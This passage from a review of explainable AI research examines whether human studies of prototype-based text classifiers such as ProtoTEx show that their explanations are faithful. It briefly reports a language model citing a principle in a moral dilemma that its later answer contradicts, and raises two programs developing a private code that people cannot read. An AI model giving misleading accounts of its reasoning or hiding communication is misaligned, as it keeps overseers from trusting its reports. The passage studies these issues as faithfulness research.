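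People annotated the data for ProtoSiTex but did not judge its explanations. The system assigns several labels to a hotel review, such as its topics, and explains them by matching parts of sentences to prototypes. In *ProtoSiTex*, Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had ten trained annotators label each of 3,002 reviews and highlight the phrase responsible for each label. Agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

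That figure measures agreement about the reviews, not whether people understand the prototypes, which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro summarizes for readers. Nareti and colleagues score the prototypes automatically on measures including how much of the data they cover and how much they differ from each other. They call the explanations "human-aligned" but do not report asking the annotators or anyone else to judge them.

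User studies are scarce partly because automatic scores are easier to produce. Schlegel and colleagues point out that researchers have to repeat a human evaluation, at some cost, for every new method, and that the results are hard to reproduce. They suggest training a program on human judgments to score new explanations, but warn that it might learn misleading shortcuts. The six studies would provide little training data because they cover only a few hundred items in total and measure different things.

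Cost is a weaker reason to skip a small study. Das and colleagues paid workers $10 an hour. If each answer takes two minutes, their 540 responses would cost $180 in wages. Comparing two conditions with 870 answers in each would cost about $580, and would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points if the answers are independent. Platform fees and the researchers' time would add to this. But if all ten ProtoSiTex annotators read every review, they made about 30,000 readings, more than 50 times the number of responses in the ProtoTEx studies.

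## Whether good human results showed that the explanations were faithful

ProtoTEx calls its explanations faithful mainly because of how the classifier works, regardless of how people interpreted the examples. This argument is sound for the prototypes inside the network, but it applies to much less of what people saw on the screen.

### Faithful by design

ProtoTEx calculates its class scores only from a sentence's distances to the 20 prototypes, so a feature of the sentence can affect the label only by changing those distances. Das and colleagues conclude that explanations based on the prototypes are "faithful by design", because a single layer of weights connects the prototypes to the prediction. Xie and colleagues make the same argument about proto-lm, where anyone with access to the network can find each prototype's exact contribution to the score.

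With ProtoTEx, a reader can compute the weighted sum of the 20 distances and compare the result with the network's own score. LIME doesn't allow this check, because the simpler model it fits can be wrong about the classifier. When researchers removed prototypes from proto-lm and iProto-Trex, the outputs changed, as they should if the prototypes matter.

Workers in the ProtoTEx studies saw five training sentences that stood in for prototypes, rather than distances, weights or vectors. The network does not use these sentences after training, so deleting them would not change any prediction.

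Das and colleagues suggest in their appendix that a prototype can be thought of as a soft cluster. Every training sentence belongs to it in inverse proportion to its distance, so a sentence twice as far away counts half as much. The training set had about 14,900 sentences. Even if all the others were ten times as far away as the nearest one, the nearest would make up less than 0.1% of the cluster, though it may still be the best single example of what the prototype represents.

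The display also left out 15 of the 20 prototypes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show how such omissions can mislead. They imagine a classifier that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. To score each species, it multiplies the input's similarity to each prototype by that species' weight for the prototype, then adds the results.

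| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, picture 1 | Similarity, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 115 |

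If the display shows only the most similar prototype, both pictures get the same explanation, that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. But the classifier labels the first bird a royal penguin and the second an emperor penguin.

Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the top prototypes a user of real image classifiers would have to see before the label was certain. The average was above ten on six of seven datasets, ranging from about 25 for car models to about 900 for a dataset with 100 classes. Users would have to see more prototypes for wrong predictions than for correct ones (141 against 12 for the cars). Certainty is a high standard, and an explanation can be useful without ruling out every other label. But users need explanations most when the model is wrong, and in those cases a short list of prototypes leaves the most uncertainty about the label.

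ProtoTEx's rescaling also makes the influence of a prototype on the screen depend partly on prototypes that the user can't see. In the earlier example, distances of 1, 4 and 7 became −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third distance falls from 7 to 4, the rescaled values become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. The second prototype now affects the score, which it didn't before, even though its distance from the sentence hasn't changed.

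The largest gap in the explanations is the encoder, which determines all the distances. An encoder could move every sentence with signs of propaganda to one point and every other sentence to a second point, with a prototype at each. The label would then depend entirely on the distances to the prototypes, so the explanation would be faithful by design. But it would explain almost nothing, because the encoder would have recognized the propaganda before the network measured any distance. ProtoTEx may be close to this. Das and colleagues report that sentences without propaganda lie nearest to the negative prototype and sentences with propaganda nearest to the others. There must be exceptions, since the model makes mistakes, but much of the sorting seems to happen in the encoder.

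### Using prototypes and conveying their use

The design argument supports the claim that the model uses its prototypes. The user studies also depended on the claim that what people saw conveys how the model uses them, which may not be true even if the model does use them.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that look up documents and cite them. It separates citations that support an answer from citations that influenced it, and treats a causal link between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition of faithfulness. A system might write an answer without using any document and then attach one that happens to agree. That citation would be correct and would help readers check the facts, but it would not be faithful, because the document did not influence the answer.

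People can judge whether the training text in a prototype explanation fits the new sentence, but they can't see whether the features they noticed are the ones that made the encoder place the two close together.

### A substitute that knows only the label

Unfaithful explanations could have matched most of the scores in the six studies. For example, a much simpler program could take the model's predicted class, find the five training texts of that class that share the most words with the input, and present them as the model's reasons. These explanations would be unfaithful because the program would get only the label from the model and would use no prototypes, distances or encoder.

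The substitute would probably do well at matching. In the ProSeNet study, the model's top prototype only had to stand out from two random ones. A review that shares several words with the review being classified should stand out at least as clearly. The substitute can also choose from the whole training set, while ProSeNet had 80 prototypes.

Ratings would not expose the substitute either. To answer Hase and Bansal's rating question, people could compare the explanation with the review and the label, but not with the network. GPT-3 was close to the substitute in the earlier experiment on irrelevant Amazon reviews, because it received only the review and its label. People still ranked its explanations just behind their favorite.

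The substitute is best suited to forward tests in which people see the explanation next to the input. If its five examples were shown with their labels, as in the proto-lm study, all five would have the predicted label, and a worker who copied that label would be right every time.

In the ProtoTEx forward test, the substitute might even have beaten the real explanations. ProtoTEx's examples were mostly propaganda whatever the model predicted, and workers got the output right 50% of the time. The substitute would show five propaganda sentences when the model predicted propaganda and five harmless ones when it did not. Unaided workers classified sentences correctly 59% of the time. If a worker judged each of the five examples with that accuracy and went with the majority, the chance of naming the right class would be

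10 × 0.59³ × 0.41² + 5 × 0.59⁴ × 0.41 + 0.59⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. This assumes that the worker's mistakes on the five examples are independent and that the examples are no harder than the test sentences.

Hase and Bansal's forward test is better protected, because people had to predict outputs for texts whose explanations they had not seen. The substitute would tell them little beyond the labels they had already studied, so it should not improve their predictions, but real prototypes did not clearly improve them either.

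The propaganda recognition results would not show whether five sentences chosen to agree with ProtoTEx's prediction had replaced the real prototypes either. Most workers who saw the prediction followed it whether or not it was right, and the substitute sentences would probably encourage them to follow it just as much as the real prototypes.

These are guesses, since none of the six studies included such a program. But a high score is evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful explanations would be unlikely to get one, and there is little reason to believe that is true of these tests.

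### Why random examples are not enough

The random examples in the ProtoTEx and proto-lm studies could come from the wrong class, and they usually had nothing to do with the subject of the input. Relevant texts from the right class would beat random texts for the same reasons that real prototypes do, even if they had no connection to the model's calculation. To find out whether people benefit from the model's own reasons, researchers would have to compare prototypes with unconnected texts that are equally relevant and from the same class.

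They could also vary how well the texts represent the prototypes. One group might see the training text nearest to each prototype, another the tenth nearest and another the hundredth nearest. If all three groups did equally well, their scores would be weak evidence that the texts represented the prototypes faithfully.

Faithfulness can also be checked without participants. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after researchers randomize the model's weights. The substitute would fail this check because it would retrieve the same five texts whenever the randomized classifier gave the same label as before, whereas the distances to the prototypes would almost certainly change.

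### Why counterfactual prediction comes closest

In a counterfactual test, the explanation does not reveal the answer. It helps people predict the effect of an edit if it shows which features the output depends on. Showing this is much of what a faithful explanation should do.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build a measure of faithfulness on this idea. They had 18 language models answer questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models then predicted the answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

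gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, accuracy rose 9.5 points from a baseline of 63.1%, which is a gain of 26% on the same scale, though the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

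The test can also expose a false explanation. In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would still answer "continue". The principle sounds reasonable, so a rating of the explanation would probably not have revealed the problem.

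The substitute could still do well when the model responds to an edit as a sensible reader would. In Hase and Bansal's successful example, the edit kept the words "a funny moment or two" and the label stayed positive. Positive reviews containing "funny" and "moment" would have pointed people to the right answer. In the failed example, the edit removed "rich" and "human" and the label changed. Positive reviews containing those words might have alerted people to the change better than the real prototype did.

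Mayne and colleagues ran something close to a substitute experiment, replacing each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the five families they compared, the average gain was 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. Each model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance, so they carried some extra information. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the one it was supposed to explain. The replacements may have been partly true, since different language models probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. Still, an explanation can improve predictions without coming from the model's own calculation.

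People may also gain much less than language models do. In Hong and Roth's experiment with follow-up questions, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, which is well within the margin of error. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Hong and Roth say they are not claiming the explanations were faithful, because a justification made up after the fact can still help people predict a model.

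Even perfect predictions of a model's outputs would not show how the model computed them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations only as claims about behavior. In one of its cases, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, but it does not show how the network got from the names to the wrong answer.

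A prototype explanation is faithful only if the model reached its label by comparing the text with particular reference points. People can predict a model's labels correctly without knowing whether it did this. For example, if one classifier used prototypes and another added up weights for single words, but both responded identically to every edit in a test, people could predict both perfectly and still be unable to tell which was which.

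Researchers could make the test harder for the substitute by choosing edits that lead the model to unexpected predictions. If a classifier of restaurant reviews depended on exclamation marks, they could delete the one in a glowing review and ask people what happens to the label. Examples that shared the review's words of praise would suggest the wrong answer. People who regularly got such questions right would have to know something specific about the model. Hase and Bansal made sure that half of their edits changed the label, but they did not choose edits whose effects would surprise a sensible reader.

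### When a faithful explanation scores badly

A low score does not show that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the exclamation-mark classifier labels "Lovely soup and such kind staff!" positive and shows its nearest prototype, "Parking is round the back!" Few people would pick this prototype as the best match, and most would rate it poorly. But it is a faithful explanation, and it could help an alert reader notice that the classifier ignores the food. Researchers who kept only the explanations people liked would discard it.

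In 2019, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warned against scoring an explanation by how well it agrees with the words that human experts consider relevant, because a mismatch may mean only that the model reasons differently from people. In the 2025 retest of ProtoTEx, people gave prototypes low ratings but predicted the output well. This could be because the model reasons differently from people, but the display also revealed much of the answer.

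A faithful explanation can also be impossible to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* considers a system in which one program describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from the description. The two programs could develop a private code that allows accurate reconstruction but looks like gibberish to a person. Soria and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their explanations often needed hundreds of prototypes to guarantee a label, and they accept that people probably could not interpret explanations with that many prototypes.

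Information from inside a model may not help with prediction either. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a language model's internal activity, and none of them improved another language model's predictions of what an edit would do. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Some of the output was also misleading, which may partly explain why the predictions did not improve. A person who sees a training text in place of a prototype has a similar difficulty, because the text does not show which of its features affected the label.

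Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness for checking human scores. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarizes Jacovi and Goldberg as arguing that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgment. But the automatic tests are also indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. If human ratings disagreed with one of these tests, either could be wrong.

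### If the aim is to be useful

Helping people is a legitimate aim for explanations. If examples make a reader better at recognizing propaganda, that is a benefit whether or not they reflect the network's calculation. Hong and Roth, for instance, set out to measure whether explanations are useful even if they are not strictly faithful.

But an explanation can help one person and harm another. In one of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, people see only the words that an explanation method selects and guess the class of the text. The method earns points when people guess the model's class, even if the model is wrong. A convincing explanation for the wrong class can show a developer the model's weaknesses, but a reader who wants to know whether a sentence is propaganda is better off without it.

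To show that prototypes are useful to that reader, a study would have to find that people detect propaganda better with the examples than with either no help or the prediction alone, on text where propaganda is about as common as in ordinary news. If the aim is to teach people to recognize propaganda, they should also do better on new sentences after the examples are removed.

If the substitute's examples helped readers as much as ProtoTEx's did, nobody would need to build a prototype network to help them, because the substitute takes little compute, works with any classifier and needs no special training. The designers would only have to describe the examples honestly, as similar sentences with the same label, not as the model's reasons.

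Some users need an explanation to be faithful for it to be useful. A writer who disputes a propaganda label needs to know what triggered it. A developer repairing the classifier may delete a prototype because the training text shown for it looks irrelevant. If that text represents the prototype badly, the developer could remove something the classifier needs without fixing the fault.
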